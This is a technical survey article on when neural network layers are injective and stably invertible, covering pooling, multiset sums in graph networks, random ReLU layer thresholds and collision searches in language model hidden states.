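A Euclidean pool outputs the norm of its vector of responses, not the largest response. Rotating that vector, which amounts to replacing the pool's filters with rotated combinations of them, doesn't change the output. For any two inputs, some rotation makes the first axis bisect the angle between their response vectors. The difference between the two norms then equals the distance between the two vectors of absolute values. This turns the problem back into phase retrieval, except that the filters must satisfy the complement condition after every possible rotation. Bruna and colleagues say that their bound for this case is tight but not easy to use.

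Applying ReLU before pooling removes the sign ambiguity, since the response a pool selects is then always positive. For max pools, the first term of the bound becomes $\sigma(J)^2$, with no splits to consider. For rectified Euclidean pools, Bruna and colleagues give a bound only when each pool has two filters, and leave the question open for larger pools.

### How many random pools are enough

For filters with independent Gaussian entries, Bruna and colleagues state that $K$ pools almost surely determine the input up to sign if $K \ge 4n$ for $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$, or $K \ge 2n - 1$ for $p = 2$. These conditions do not depend on the pool size, which affects only the stability of the inverse. For maxout, which outputs the largest response without taking absolute values, they give the condition $K \ge 2n + 1$, with no sign ambiguity. They do not cover rectified pools, because with random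 filters some inputs may activate fewer than $n$ filters.

Bruna and colleagues' argument for max pools has a gap. It assumes that two random $n$-dimensional subspaces meet only at zero, but the space may have as few as $n + 1$ dimensions, and there they must share nonzero vectors if $n \ge 2$. Counting equations repairs the argument and shows that $2n$ pools are enough. Suppose $x$ and $x'$ give the same outputs. Each pool then gives one linear equation in their $2n$ coordinates, because the winning response to $x$ equals plus or minus the winning response to $x'$. If $n$ pools have the same winner for both inputs and a plus sign, then almost surely $x = x'$; if the sign is minus, $x = -x'$. Otherwise the $2n$ equations are almost surely independent, and the only solution is $x = x' = 0$. Bruna and colleagues suspected that their count was not tight.

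Two different inputs can still give the same outputs with $2n - 1$ max pools. For example, adding a third pool with filters $(2, 1)$ and $(1, -3)$ to the two pools in the plane above still leaves a collision, because the inputs $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ both give 2, 3 and 5.

### The recovery experiments

Bruna and colleagues also tried to recover inputs from pooled outputs, using pools of two filters that were either random or learned from the data. They did not measure Lipschitz constants, because they knew of no good way to do so experimentally.

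Bruna and colleagues mainly used alternating minimisation, which starts from a guess at the input and repeats two steps. First, it computes the filter responses to the current guess and rescales them so that each pool has the observed output. Then it finds the input whose responses best fit the rescaled ones, which becomes the next guess. The method may settle on a wrong answer even when the pooling is invertible, so the starting point matters. When they had training data, they found the ten training examples whose pooled outputs were most similar to the observed one and started from their principal component, the direction that best summarises them.

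They compared this with existing phase retrieval software, which works only for Euclidean pools without rectification. They label the baseline PhaseLift, which turns the problem into a convex one, but they also write that they report only the results of a related method, PhaseCut. They scored recovery by the squared cosine of the angle between the recovered vector and the true one, so 1 means perfect recovery up to sign and length.

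| Data | Numbers per input | Pools | Alternating minimisation, nearest-neighbour start | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, reduced | 100 | 130 | exact | 0.48 |
| 16 × 16 photograph patches | 256 | 330 | 0.97 | 0.39 |

The baseline had no access to training data, so the comparison favours the other method. On Gaussian data in 20 and 40 dimensions, which has no structure to learn, the baseline did better than alternating minimisation from a random start.

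Exact recovery from 130 pools does not show that the pooling is injective on $\mathbb{R}^{100}$. The theorem for Euclidean pools requires 199. Digits occupy only a small part of that space, and starting from the nearest neighbour takes advantage of this. Bruna and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the data changes how invertible the pooling is, and that their theory barely addresses this.

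Recovery was about equally difficult for $p = 1$, 2 and $\infty$. Rectification made recovery easier with random starts and random filters. But Bruna and colleagues warn that these findings may depend on the optimiser. With the nearest-neighbour start, for example, results were sometimes better without rectification. They attribute this to the algorithm's second step, which has only about half as many responses to fit after rectification, rather than to a difference in how hard the problems are.

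### Pooling over sets and graphs

Some networks pool over a collection of separate elements. For example, a graph neural network represents each node of a graph, such as an atom in a molecule, by a vector, and updates that vector by pooling the vectors of the neighbouring nodes. The neighbours have no natural order, and several may have the same vector, so the input to the pool is a multiset, a collection in which order does not matter but repeats count.

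Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, compared the sum, mean and maximum as ways of pooling multisets. The maximum does not depend on repeats, so $\{a, a, b\}$ and $\{a, b\}$ have the same maximum. The mean depends only on the proportions of the elements, so $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, a, b, b\}$ have the same mean. Encoding each element as another vector before pooling does not help, as *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) notes. The multisets $\{a\}$ and $\{a, a\}$ have the same mean and the same maximum whatever vector represents $a$.

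The plain sum also has collisions, such as $\{1, 3\}$ and $\{2, 2\}$, but here encoding the elements before summing can remove them. Xu and colleagues prove that such an encoding exists whenever the elements come from a countable set and the multisets have bounded size. For example, if each multiset has at most nine elements, the $i$-th possible element can be encoded as $10^{-i}$. The $i$-th decimal digit of the sum is then the number of copies of that element, so a sum of 0.201 can only come from two copies of the first element and one of the third.

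This encoding must be nonlinear. A redundant linear map can make $p$-norm pools invertible, but over a set the same map $T$ acts on every element. Since $Tx_1 + Tx_2 = T(x_1 + x_2)$, two multisets with the same sum before the map also have the same sum after it. *Breaking the Expressive Bottlenecks of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) makes this point for both sums and means.

A graph network can map different graphs to the same output even if its pooling is injective. Xu and colleagues show that such networks can distinguish two graphs only if the Weisfeiler–Lehman test can. This test repeatedly relabels each node according to its current label and the multiset of its neighbours' labels. It cannot distinguish a ring of six identical nodes from two rings of three, because every node in both graphs has two identical neighbours. A network matches the test if it has enough layers and every step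 is injective, including the final pooling over nodes.

Xu and colleagues left multisets of arbitrary real vectors for future work. Amir, Gortler and colleagues (2023) study them in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs*, where each neuron's output is summed over the elements. If the multisets contain at most $k$ vectors from $\mathbb{R}^d$, and the activation function is real-analytic (equal to its own power series near every point) but not a polynomial, as with tanh, then $2kd + 1$ neurons give an injective map for almost all weights and biases. At least $kd$ neurons are necessary. For up to ten points in three dimensions, this means that 61 neurons are enough and at least 30 are necessary. If the elements come from a countable set, one neuron is enough.

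The proof first shows that for any two different multisets, some neuron gives different sums, because networks with a non-polynomial activation can approximate any continuous function. It then uses what Amir and colleagues call the finite witness theorem to replace the infinite family of possible neurons with a finite random sample. A pair of multisets has up to $2kd$ coordinates, and each random neuron almost surely lowers by at least one the dimension of the set of pairs not yet separated. After $2kd + 1$ neurons, no such pairs remain. This works because an analytic function of the weights is either zero everywhere or non-zero for almost all weights.

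If a network uses ReLU or another piecewise-linear activation, summing its outputs over multisets of real vectors from an open set is not injective, however many neurons the network has. The network is affine on some small region of that set. If $x$ is inside the region and $e$ is a small nonzero vector, the changes in output from $x$ to $x + e$ and from $x$ to $x - e$ cancel, so the multisets $\{x + e, x - e\}$ and $\{x, x\}$ have the same sum. This is true even if the ReLU layer is injective on single vectors.

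### How unstable sums over sets are

The same pairs of multisets make analytic sums unstable. For example, a multiset of two numbers can be pooled by encoding each number $t$ as $(t, t^2)$ and adding the results. This sum is injective, because the total and the sum of squares determine both numbers. The multisets $\{2, 2\}$ and $\{1.9, 2.1\}$ give $(4, 8)$ and $(4, 8.02)$. If the second multiset is $\{1.99, 2.01\}$ instead, its elements are ten times closer to 2, but the gap between the outputs is a hundred times smaller, 0.0002, so $c = 0$. Amir and colleagues prove that $c = 0$ for every sum whose encoding is differentiable at even one point, because a function is almost linear near a point where it is differentiable.

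*On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks* (Davidson and Dym, 2024) uses an exponent $\alpha$ to compare sums that all have $c = 0$. For any two multisets at distance $D$, the root mean square difference between their outputs, taken over random weights, must be at least a constant times $D^\alpha$. An exponent of 1 corresponds to a positive lower Lipschitz constant on average, and larger exponents mean that nearby multisets are harder to tell apart.

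The ReLU sum has exponent 3/2 if the biases cover the range of the data. The inputs $\{-\epsilon, \epsilon\}$ and $\{-2\epsilon, 2\epsilon\}$ show why. A ReLU neuron gives them different sums only if its threshold lies between $-2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$, which happens with probability proportional to $\epsilon$. The sums then differ by about $\epsilon$, so the mean squared difference is about $\epsilon \cdot \epsilon^2 = \epsilon^3$, and its square root is about $\epsilon^{3/2}$.

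For smooth activations, the exponent is at least $k$, the maximum number of elements. For example, the multisets $\{0, 4, 5\}$ and $\{1, 2, 6\}$ have the same sum, 9, and the same sum of squares, 41. If we multiply all the elements by a small $\epsilon$ and subtract one multiset's output from the other's, the first- and second-order terms in a smooth neuron's power series cancel, so the outputs differ only by about $\epsilon^3$. Larger multisets can agree in more powers, and with ten elements and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the difference can be of order $10^{-20}$.

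So the smooth sum, though injective, can separate close multisets much less well than the ReLU sum, which is not injective. A wide enough random ReLU layer very probably contains a neuron that separates any one pair of multisets chosen in advance, but every such layer gives some other pair the same sum.

Sorting avoids the problem. Davidson and Dym analyse a pool that projects the elements onto a random direction, sorts the resulting numbers and takes a weighted sum of the sorted list. Its exponent is 1, and enough independent copies together are injective with a positive $c$.

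The sums get worse as the network gets deeper. In a graph network with $T$ layers, the exponent is at least $1 + (T + 1)/2$ for ReLU sums and $2^{T+1}$ for smooth ones. With three layers, it is at least 3 for ReLU sums and 16 for smooth ones. The sorting network's exponent is 1 at any depth.

Amir and colleagues compared networks with the Weisfeiler–Lehman test on 600 graphs. Networks with analytic activations matched the test on every graph, even with a single number per node. With one number per node, ReLU networks failed on 17 graphs; with 50 they failed on five, and with 100 on none. When the test distinguished two nodes, the analytic networks typically placed them about 0.1 apart, but the closest pairs were only about $10^{-7}$ apart, near the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic for numbers around 1. Amir and colleagues stress that they do not claim analytic activations work better in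 practice.

Davidson and Dym tested whether training can overcome such weak separation. They built pairs of trees that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test distinguishes but whose nodes have very similar features, and trained networks to classify them. Five networks without sorting or similar safeguards, including one that Xu and colleagues designed to match the test, reached an accuracy of 0.5, no better than guessing. The sorting network and a ReLU network whose thresholds adapt to the range of the data both reached 1.0.

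On ordinary datasets the differences were much smaller. On Mutag, a standard set of molecules, the sorting network scored 91.0% and the network of Xu and colleagues 89.4%, each with a spread of about six percentage points. On one of two peptide tasks, a standard network that pools by a form of averaging did slightly better than the sorting network.

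## How wide a random ReLU layer must be

An injective ReLU layer needs at least two neurons per input dimension, and two are enough only if the rows of its weight matrix form pairs that point in opposite directions. Random rows almost never do, so a random layer must be wider. The usual model has no biases and an $m \times n$ weight matrix $W$ with independent standard normal entries. As $n$ and $m$ grow with $m/n$ fixed, the probability that the layer is injective on $\mathbb{R}^n$ tends to zero if the ratio is low and to one if it is high. Several kinds of calculation put the change at a ratio of about 6.7, and a preprint from October 2026 claims to prove that it happens at a single sharp threshold.

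### Counting active neurons

With probability one, any $n$ rows of $W$ are linearly independent. The layer is then injective exactly when every nonzero input activates at least $n$ neurons.

To see why, suppose some input $u$ activates fewer than $n$ neurons. If any neurons have pre-activation zero at $u$, a tiny change to $u$ makes all of them negative without affecting the other signs. Fewer than $n$ rows cannot span $\mathbb{R}^n$, so some nonzero $v$ is orthogonal to every active row. A short step from $u$ along $v$ leaves the active neurons unchanged and the inactive ones negative, so the layer maps both inputs to the same output.

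Conversely, suppose every nonzero input activates at least $n$ neurons. The rows active at the midpoint of two different inputs then span $\mathbb{R}^n$, so at least one of them gives the two inputs different values. As in the proof of Freeman and Haider's bound, ReLU preserves at least half of that difference, so the outputs differ. (If the midpoint is zero, the same argument applies to all the rows.)

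Rescaling an input does not change which neurons it activates, so only its direction matters. For a fixed direction, each neuron is active with probability one half, so about $m/2$ neurons are active. But injectivity depends on the direction with the fewest active neurons, and that direction depends on the weights.

For input dimension $n = 1000$, a layer with paired rows can be injective with 2,000 outputs, while a Gaussian layer needs about 6,700. In a Gaussian layer of that width, a typical input activates about 3,350 neurons, with a standard deviation of 41, but the input that activates the fewest activates only about 1,000. The probability that an input chosen before the weights are drawn activates so few is below $10^{-790}$. Such inputs still exist because the 6,700 neurons divide the input space into more than $10^{1200}$ regions, each with its own set of active neurons.

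### Recovering one input or all of them

*Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* gives a much smaller ratio of 2.1. It showed that a Gaussian layer of this width can, with high probability, be inverted about a fixed point, meaning an input chosen before the weights are drawn. With $n = 1000$ and $m = 2100$, such an input activates 1,050 neurons on average and fewer than 1,000 only about 1.4% of the time. Failures become rarer as $n$ grows. Global injectivity instead requires a single draw of the weights to work for every input.

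Puthawala and colleagues showed the difference with a simple bad input, $x_0$. They scaled each row of $W$ to length one, averaged the rows and reversed the sign, so $x_0$ tends to point away from the rows. Up to a common positive factor, each neuron's value at $x_0$ is roughly normal with mean $-\sqrt{n}$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{m}$. When $m/n = 2.1$, this value is positive with probability about 0.25. For $n = 1000$, $x_0$ therefore activates about 515 neurons, half as many as a typical input.

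Puthawala and colleagues used MNIST digits as inputs, so $n$ was 784 and the layer had about 1,650 outputs. They chose two digits and formed a grid of images by interpolating between each digit and $x_0$. Some of these images activated fewer than 784 neurons, and each of those shares its output with infinitely many nearby images. They then took the outputs of three images from the grid, added noise with a tenth of the signal's power, and tried to recover the images by gradient descent. Even when they kept the best of ten attempts, they recovered the images with too few active neurons less well.

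The same direction $x_0$ also rules out injectivity for somewhat wider layers, because for large $n$ it activates fewer than $n$ neurons at any ratio below about 3.4. Puthawala and colleagues estimated this threshold at about 3.5 from simulations.

### Lower bounds from Cover's theorem

Each neuron changes sign across a hyperplane through the origin. For random rows, $m$ such hyperplanes divide $\mathbb{R}^n$ into

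$$2\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\binom{m-1}{j}$$

regions. Three lines through the origin, for example, divide the plane into $2(1 + 2) = 6$ regions. There are $2^3 = 8$ ways to assign signs to three neurons, so two of them never occur. By symmetry, all eight are equally likely to be missing, and the probability that some input makes all three neurons negative is $6/8$.

By Cover's 1965 theorem, the probability that some input switches off all $m$ neurons equals the probability that $m - 1$ tosses of a fair coin give fewer than $n$ heads. For large $n$, this probability is close to one if $m/n$ is below 2 and close to zero if it is above 2.

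It gives a lower bound of 3 on the threshold. For a set of slightly fewer than $2n$ rows, some input switches all of them off. If $m$ is below $3n$ by a fixed proportion, fewer than $n$ rows remain, so that input activates fewer than $n$ neurons.

Assuming that all the others are active is too pessimistic, because the input depends only on the first $2n$ or so rows, so each remaining neuron is active with probability one half. About $(m - 2n)/2$ neurons are then active, which is fewer than $n$ whenever $m < 4n$. *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, 2026) uses this argument to raise the lower bound to 4. Puthawala and colleagues' earlier bound was 3.3, although their abstract gives 3.4.

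### Upper bounds and a heuristic that failed

An upper bound requires showing that no input activates fewer than $n$ neurons. Puthawala and colleagues used Cover's formula to find, for each set of $m - n + 1$ rows, the probability that some input switches off the whole set, and then added up these probabilities. The total tends to zero at ratios of 10.5 and above. Paleka and Clum later lowered this bound to 9.091. Counting regions gives almost the same number, because the expected number of regions with fewer than $n$ active neurons tends to zero above a ratio of about 9.09.

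Such an average can be large even when the quantity is nearly always zero. For example, a quantity that is a million once in a thousand cases and zero otherwise has an average of 1,000. For $n = 1000$ and $m = 8000$, the average number of regions with too few active neurons is more than $10^{200}$, but almost every large layer with $m/n = 8$ has none.

Clum, Paleka, Bandeira and Mixon tried a geometric approach. Before rectification, the layer maps $\mathbb{R}^n$ onto a random $n$-dimensional subspace of $\mathbb{R}^m$. The layer is injective exactly when this subspace contains no nonzero vector with fewer than $n$ positive coordinates. Such vectors form a union of many convex cones, and they aimed to find the probability that the subspace meets this union.

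Integral geometry has exact formulas for averages over random subspaces, but they apply only to additive quantities, where the value for a union is the sum of the values for the two parts minus the value for their overlap. The Euler characteristic is additive, while whether an intersection is empty is not. For convex cones the two agree, because the Euler characteristic is 1 if the subspace meets the cone and 0 if it does not. For more complicated shapes, the Euler characteristic can fail to show whether the intersection is empty. In the plane it is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes, so it is 2 for two discs and 0 for a ring.

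The heuristic replaces the probability with the average Euler characteristic. A non-rigorous calculation showed that this average changes from exponentially large to exponentially small at a ratio of about 8.34, which led to the conjecture that this ratio was the threshold.

*Injectivity of ReLU networks* disproves the conjecture by showing that layers with a ratio above about 7.65 are injective with probability tending to one. The proof uses a theorem of Gordon's to reduce a problem about a Gaussian matrix to a simpler one about Gaussian vectors. In effect, it is enough to show that a Gaussian vector $g$ in $\mathbb{R}^m$ is farther than $\sqrt{n}$ from every forbidden vector.

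The forbidden vector nearest to $g$ keeps the largest $n - 1$ coordinates of $g$ and replaces the other positive ones with zero. For $n = 1000$ and $m = 7650$, about 3,825 coordinates of $g$ are positive, and the largest 1,000 are above about 1.12. The squares of the other 2,825 add up to about 1,000, so the distance from $g$ to the forbidden vector is about $\sqrt{1000}$, which is just at the limit. In a wider layer, more coordinates have to change and the distance is greater.

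So between 7.65 and 8.34, the subspace almost never contains a forbidden vector, but the average Euler characteristic is exponentially large. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* suggests that the average may be dominated by very rare weight matrices for which the Euler characteristic is enormous. This explanation is still a conjecture.

### The spherical perceptron

The same paper also predicts the threshold itself, by translating the problem into one from statistical physics. A perceptron is a single artificial neuron that sorts patterns into two classes by the sign of an inner product. Here the patterns are the rows of $W$, the perceptron's weights are a unit vector $u$, and the goal is for every pattern to have a negative inner product with $u$. The number of errors, $H(u)$, is then the number of neurons that $u$ activates in the ReLU layer. Physicists call this model the spherical perceptron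 because $u$ lies on a sphere, and they call $H(u)$ its energy.

By Cover's theorem, a perceptron can avoid all errors when there are fewer than about $2n$ patterns. For injectivity, we need to know how many patterns there must be before even the best $u$ makes $n$ errors. This is harder because methods that rely on convexity no longer apply directly when there are more than $2n$ patterns.

The minimum of $H$ is difficult to analyse, so physicists start from a soft minimum,

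$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\text{average of } e^{-\beta H(u)} \text{ over all directions } u\right).$$

Directions with few errors contribute most to the average, especially when $\beta$ is large. Suppose there were only four directions, with 2, 5, 5 and 6 errors. The soft minimum is 3.27 for $\beta = 1$, 2.28 for $\beta = 5$ and 2.03 for $\beta = 50$, approaching the true minimum of 2. For large $\beta$, it exceeds the true minimum by about $(\log 4)/\beta$, because one direction in four attains that minimum. If a smaller fraction of directions attained it, $\beta$ would have to be larger for the soft minimum to be equally close.

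The soft minimum depends on how the directions with few errors are arranged. Nearby directions give most rows the same sign, so they have similar numbers of errors. Suppose we keep $W$ fixed and pick two directions independently, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-\beta H(u)}$. Their inner product, called the overlap, is close to 1 if they are nearly the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

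In the simplest arrangement, which physicists call replica symmetry, almost every pair of good directions has the same overlap. Alternatively, the good directions may form clusters, with larger overlaps within a cluster than between clusters. These clusters may in turn belong to larger clusters, and so on. Full replica symmetry breaking allows arbitrarily many levels of clusters. Giorgio Parisi devised this scheme for a related model.

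Finding the soft minimum for random weights requires the average of $\log Z$. The replica method computes the average of $Z^r$ for whole numbers $r$, which amounts to studying $r$ copies, or replicas, of $u$ with the same weights. It then extends the formula to values of $r$ near zero, where $(Z^r - 1)/r$ approaches $\log Z$. This step is not rigorous, because a function's values at whole numbers do not determine its values elsewhere. For example, adding $\sin(\pi r)$ to a function changes its slope at zero without changing its values at whole numbers.

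With replica symmetry, the method gives a threshold of 7.6477, the same number that Gordon's theorem proves as an upper bound. But a stability check shows that this solution cannot be the right one for the true minimum. More levels of clustering give lower estimates, and *Injectivity of ReLU networks* predicts that they converge to a value between 6.6979 and 6.6982. A separate non-rigorous argument in the same paper puts the threshold above 5.32. Xie computed estimates for up to 16 levels:

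| Levels of clustering | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6477 |
| 1 | 6.7157 |
| 2 | 6.7004 |
| 4 | 6.6987 |
| 8 | 6.6981 |
| 16 | 6.6981 |

Stojnic (2024), in *Injectivity capacity of ReLU gates*, reached nearly the same numbers with lifting, a series of refinements of Gordon's comparison. Partial lifting gives 7.4486, and full lifting gives 6.7157 at its second level and 6.7004 at its third. As Xie explains, partial lifting is a one-sided comparison, so 7.4486 can serve as an upper bound on the threshold. Full lifting treats the comparison as an equality, which requires assuming that certain parameters remain at stationary points throughout a gradual change from one model to the other, and that either the overlaps concentrate or the error terms vanish. Solving the equations at the end of that change gives the numbers but does not show that the assumptions hold.

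The agreement between the two methods is some evidence for a threshold near 6.7, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be, because both build on similar hierarchies of correlations.

### The claimed proof

In a preprint, Xie claims to prove that the threshold is sharp, meaning that the probability of injectivity tends to zero below it and to one above it. Xie also claims to prove that the formula with arbitrarily many levels gives the threshold's exact location. The theorem does not cover the case exactly at the threshold.

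The proof first shows that the physicists' formula gives the correct soft minimum for every fixed $\beta$. One half compares layers with slightly different numbers of inputs by restricting the larger one to a random subspace, where its rows remain Gaussian. The other half gradually replaces the original model with one built from a tree of correlated Gaussian variables and bounds the error.

Xie then has to show that the soft minimum approaches the true minimum. On a high-dimensional sphere, the best directions might occupy such a small fraction of the surface that they barely affect the soft minimum at any fixed $\beta$. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* identified this difficulty but did not resolve it. Xie proves that the directions within $\delta n$ errors of the minimum occupy at least a fraction $e^{-Cn}$ of the sphere, where $C$ depends on $\delta$ but not on $n$. After division by $n$,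 the soft minimum therefore exceeds the true minimum by at most about $\delta + C/\beta$, which can be made small by choosing a small $\delta$ and then a large $\beta$.

Let $e(\alpha)$ be the limit of the smallest number of active neurons divided by $n$, at width ratio $\alpha$. Xie shows that $e$ is convex and starts at zero, so it crosses 1, the level needed for injectivity, at most once. Changing one row of $W$ changes the smallest number of active neurons by at most one, so for large $n$ this number divided by $n$ is close to $e(\alpha)$ for nearly every random layer.

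The theorem gives the threshold in terms of an optimisation over infinitely many parameters, not as a decimal value. Each estimate in the table would be a valid upper bound if computed exactly, but Xie used floating-point arithmetic. To avoid rounding error, Xie evaluated a one-level estimate with exact fractions and found $e(7) > 1.06$, which puts the threshold below 7. Since $e$ rises by at most one half for each unit of width ratio, the threshold is also below 6.88. The preprint proves only the elementary lower bound of 4, so 6.698 remains a numerical estimate.

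The preprint is very new, and specialists may need months to check a proof of this length. An error in the proof would not affect the argument for 4 or the separately proved upper bound of 7.65.

### Several random layers

A network is injective if every layer is injective on its full input space, but each layer must then be several times wider than the one before. At a ratio of 6.7 per layer, three layers need about 300 times as many outputs as inputs, and four need about 2,000 times as many. These widths are far larger than necessary, because the second layer receives only the outputs of the first, which form an $n$-dimensional surface. According to *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, Paleka and Clum used this fact to show that a width proportional to $nL\log L$ is enough for $L$ layers.

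*Deep ReLU networks* (Stojnic, 2024) extended the perceptron approach to compute numerical bounds. Suppose that two inputs to a two-layer network give the same final output, and that the first layer is injective. For a given choice of active first-layer neurons, the difference between the two first-layer outputs depends linearly on the $2n$ coordinates of the two inputs, so it lies in a space of at most $2n$ dimensions. Each active second-layer neuron gives one linear equation for this difference. If at least $2n$ are active, the difference is almost surely zero, and the two inputs are equal because the first layer is injective.

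It is therefore enough that every input activates at least $2n$ neurons in the second layer. Stojnic calls this strong injectivity and finds that 12.35 second-layer neurons per input dimension are enough when the first layer has 6.7004 per input dimension. For $n = 1000$, the layers have about 6,700 and 12,350 neurons. Applying the 6.7004 ratio to each layer in turn would require about 45,000 neurons in the second.

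Stojnic's weak injectivity requires only $n$ active neurons in the last layer. The bounds are then 6.7004, 8.267, 9.49 and 10.124 final outputs per input for one to four layers, so the fourth layer is only about 7% wider than the third. Stojnic concludes that the required expansion almost disappears by the fourth layer. But weak injectivity does not rule out all collisions in a network with more than one layer. For two layers with slightly more than $n$ active neurons in the second, counting dimensions shows only that the inputs involved in collisions have measure zero. An overview in the paper says that weak injectivity covers all inputs and strong injectivity covers a given input, but the derivation supports the reverse.

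Puthawala and colleagues avoid the growth in width by inserting random linear maps between injective networks. Each map can reduce the dimension to as low as $2n + 1$ and still almost surely send different points of the $n$-dimensional surface to different outputs. With 1,000 inputs, the width can return to 2,001 after every expansion, however deep the network is.

### Trained weights and real inputs

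The threshold near 6.7 depends on the rows being independent. At least in the physicists' calculation, the entries don't have to be Gaussian, since the soft minimum has the same limit for other independent entries with mean zero, variance one and bounded third moments. The rows of a trained layer are not independent, because they all come from the same data. A layer with paired rows can be injective at a ratio of 2, while a layer whose weights are all positive sends every all-negative input to zero, however wide it is.

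Puthawala and colleagues show that neurons with negative biases do not help make a layer injective on $\mathbb{R}^n$, because they are inactive for all small enough inputs. If half the biases are negative, independently of the weights, a Gaussian layer with 1,000 input dimensions needs about 13,400 neurons to be injective.

After training, a typical input may no longer activate half the neurons. In the digit classifier of Behrmann and colleagues, some test images activated fewer than 723 of the 3,500 first-layer neurons, too few to determine the image. In a random layer of that size, any given image would activate about 1,750 neurons, and the layer's output would almost certainly determine each test image. But with about 4.5 neurons per input dimension, the output would not determine every possible input.

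A ratio above the threshold does not guarantee a stable inverse. Just above it, the worst input activates only slightly more than $n$ neurons. A square matrix with $n$ independent Gaussian rows typically shrinks some direction to about $1/n$ of the length it gives a typical vector, and the rows activated by the worst input may shrink some direction at least as much. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* leaves the lower Lipschitz constant of a random layer in this range as an open problem.

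A ratio below the threshold, however, may do no harm in practice. The theorem implies that some direction in $\mathbb{R}^n$ activates too few neurons, but there may be no real inputs near it. The point $x_0$ in the MNIST demonstration is an average of random vectors and looks like static. At a ratio of 2.1, the layer could still recover the digit that Puthawala and colleagues checked, and it failed only among the blends with $x_0$.

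## Tests on trained language models: collisions, rounding and prompt recovery

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely maps different prompts to different last-token states, and that this remains true after any finite number of gradient-descent steps. They assume weights drawn from a probability density and real-analytic activation functions such as GELU. The theorem does not establish whether a particular trained model has collisions or how close its states come to colliding. Researchers have tested this by comparing the states of many prompts, rounding the states, and trying to recover the prompts from them.

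### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, Python code and two large text collections, C4 and The Pile. They ran the prompts through several trained models and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions in any model or layer.

Computed states contain rounding errors, so Nikolaou and colleagues counted two states as equal if every coordinate agreed to within about one part in 100,000. Their charts also mark a distance of $10^{-6}$ as the collision threshold. The smallest distances they found were far above it:

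| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4 (14B), 4-bit weights | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The closest pairs of prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were nearly identical pieces of Python code that differed only in line breaks at the end. Prompts that only shared a predicted next word were farther apart. The researchers added the unfinished sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The models always predicted "dog", but the smallest distance between any two prompts in the last layer was 3.5 for Mistral-7B and 6.2 for Llama-3.1-8B.

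A random sample may contain few prompts that are very similar, so Nikolaou and colleagues also took the ten prompts whose states were closest to another prompt's, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared the resulting states. They found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, but this figure fits only Gemma, whose vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens gives 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts. The same calculation for GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens, gives a total of about 12.6 billion pairs.

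These searches cover a tiny share of the possible prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts, so even if all 100,000 sampled prompts had that length, they would be one in $10^{42}$ of them. The extension test covered about 2.6 million Gemma prompts, which equals 0.004% of the number of possible two-token prompts and a far smaller share of the number of longer ones.

The searches put an upper limit on how common collisions can be among texts of this kind. If one random pair in a billion collided, a sample of 5 billion pairs would contain about five collisions on average. The searches give no such limit for other prompts, such as long strings of random tokens.

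Some of the distances reported in the paper are inconsistent. For Llama-3.1-8B at full precision, the table above gives a last-layer minimum of 0.620, but another table in the paper gives 1.274. For Mistral-7B, the table above gives that same value, 1.274, but the other table gives 1.136. Nikolaou and colleagues do not explain the differences, which could come from a different sample of prompts or a copying error. All of these values are far above the threshold, so the conclusion about collisions is unaffected, but the exact margins are uncertain.

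### How far apart the states are

A distance of 0.6 may be large or small depending on the length of the state vectors, so von Strauss also measured distances relative to their average length. He took 100,000 film reviews and web texts, cut them to the same number of tokens, and ran them through Llama 3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models ran in 16-bit arithmetic, and no two states were identical in any layer.

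For each prompt, von Strauss found the distance from its state to the nearest state of any other prompt, then reported the 1st percentile of these distances. This is more robust to outliers than the smallest distance, which is the separation margin, but it can be much larger. With 100,000 prompts, a thousand have a neighbour closer than the reported value, and the closest pair may be much closer.

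The raw distances grew with depth, mainly because the states got longer. Divided by the average state length, the distances stayed roughly constant across layers and model sizes. These relative distances were typically larger in the Llama models than in the Qwen models. In a small GPT-2 model that von Strauss trained from scratch, the nearest other state was at least about 0.2 average state lengths away for 99% of the prompts, and this figure showed no trend during training.

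Von Strauss also estimated a lower Lipschitz constant, using the distance between two prompts' states divided by the number of positions at which their tokens differ. If two prompts differ at 100 positions and their states are 5 apart, the ratio is 0.05. He computed this ratio for 50,000 random pairs and again reported the value that 1% of them fall below. For the small GPT-2, this value was about 0.002, relative to the average length.

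The estimate fell as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens. Von Strauss interprets this as a sign that the models compress long prompts more, but much of the fall may come from how he measured distance. Two unrelated texts differ at nearly every position, so the ratio divides the distance between their states by almost the full length of the prompt. Even if the states of 512-token texts are as far apart as those of 16-token texts, the ratio for the longer texts is about 32 times smaller. Random pairs also almost never differ by a single token, so the estimate doesn't measure how little a state may move when one token changes.

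### Rounding the states

Software often rounds hidden states to save memory. Suppose it rounds each coordinate to the nearest multiple of a step $\delta$. Each coordinate then moves by at most $\delta/2$, so a state with $d$ coordinates moves by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. As errors below half the separation margin $m$ cannot cause a collision, von Strauss concludes that rounding is safe if

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

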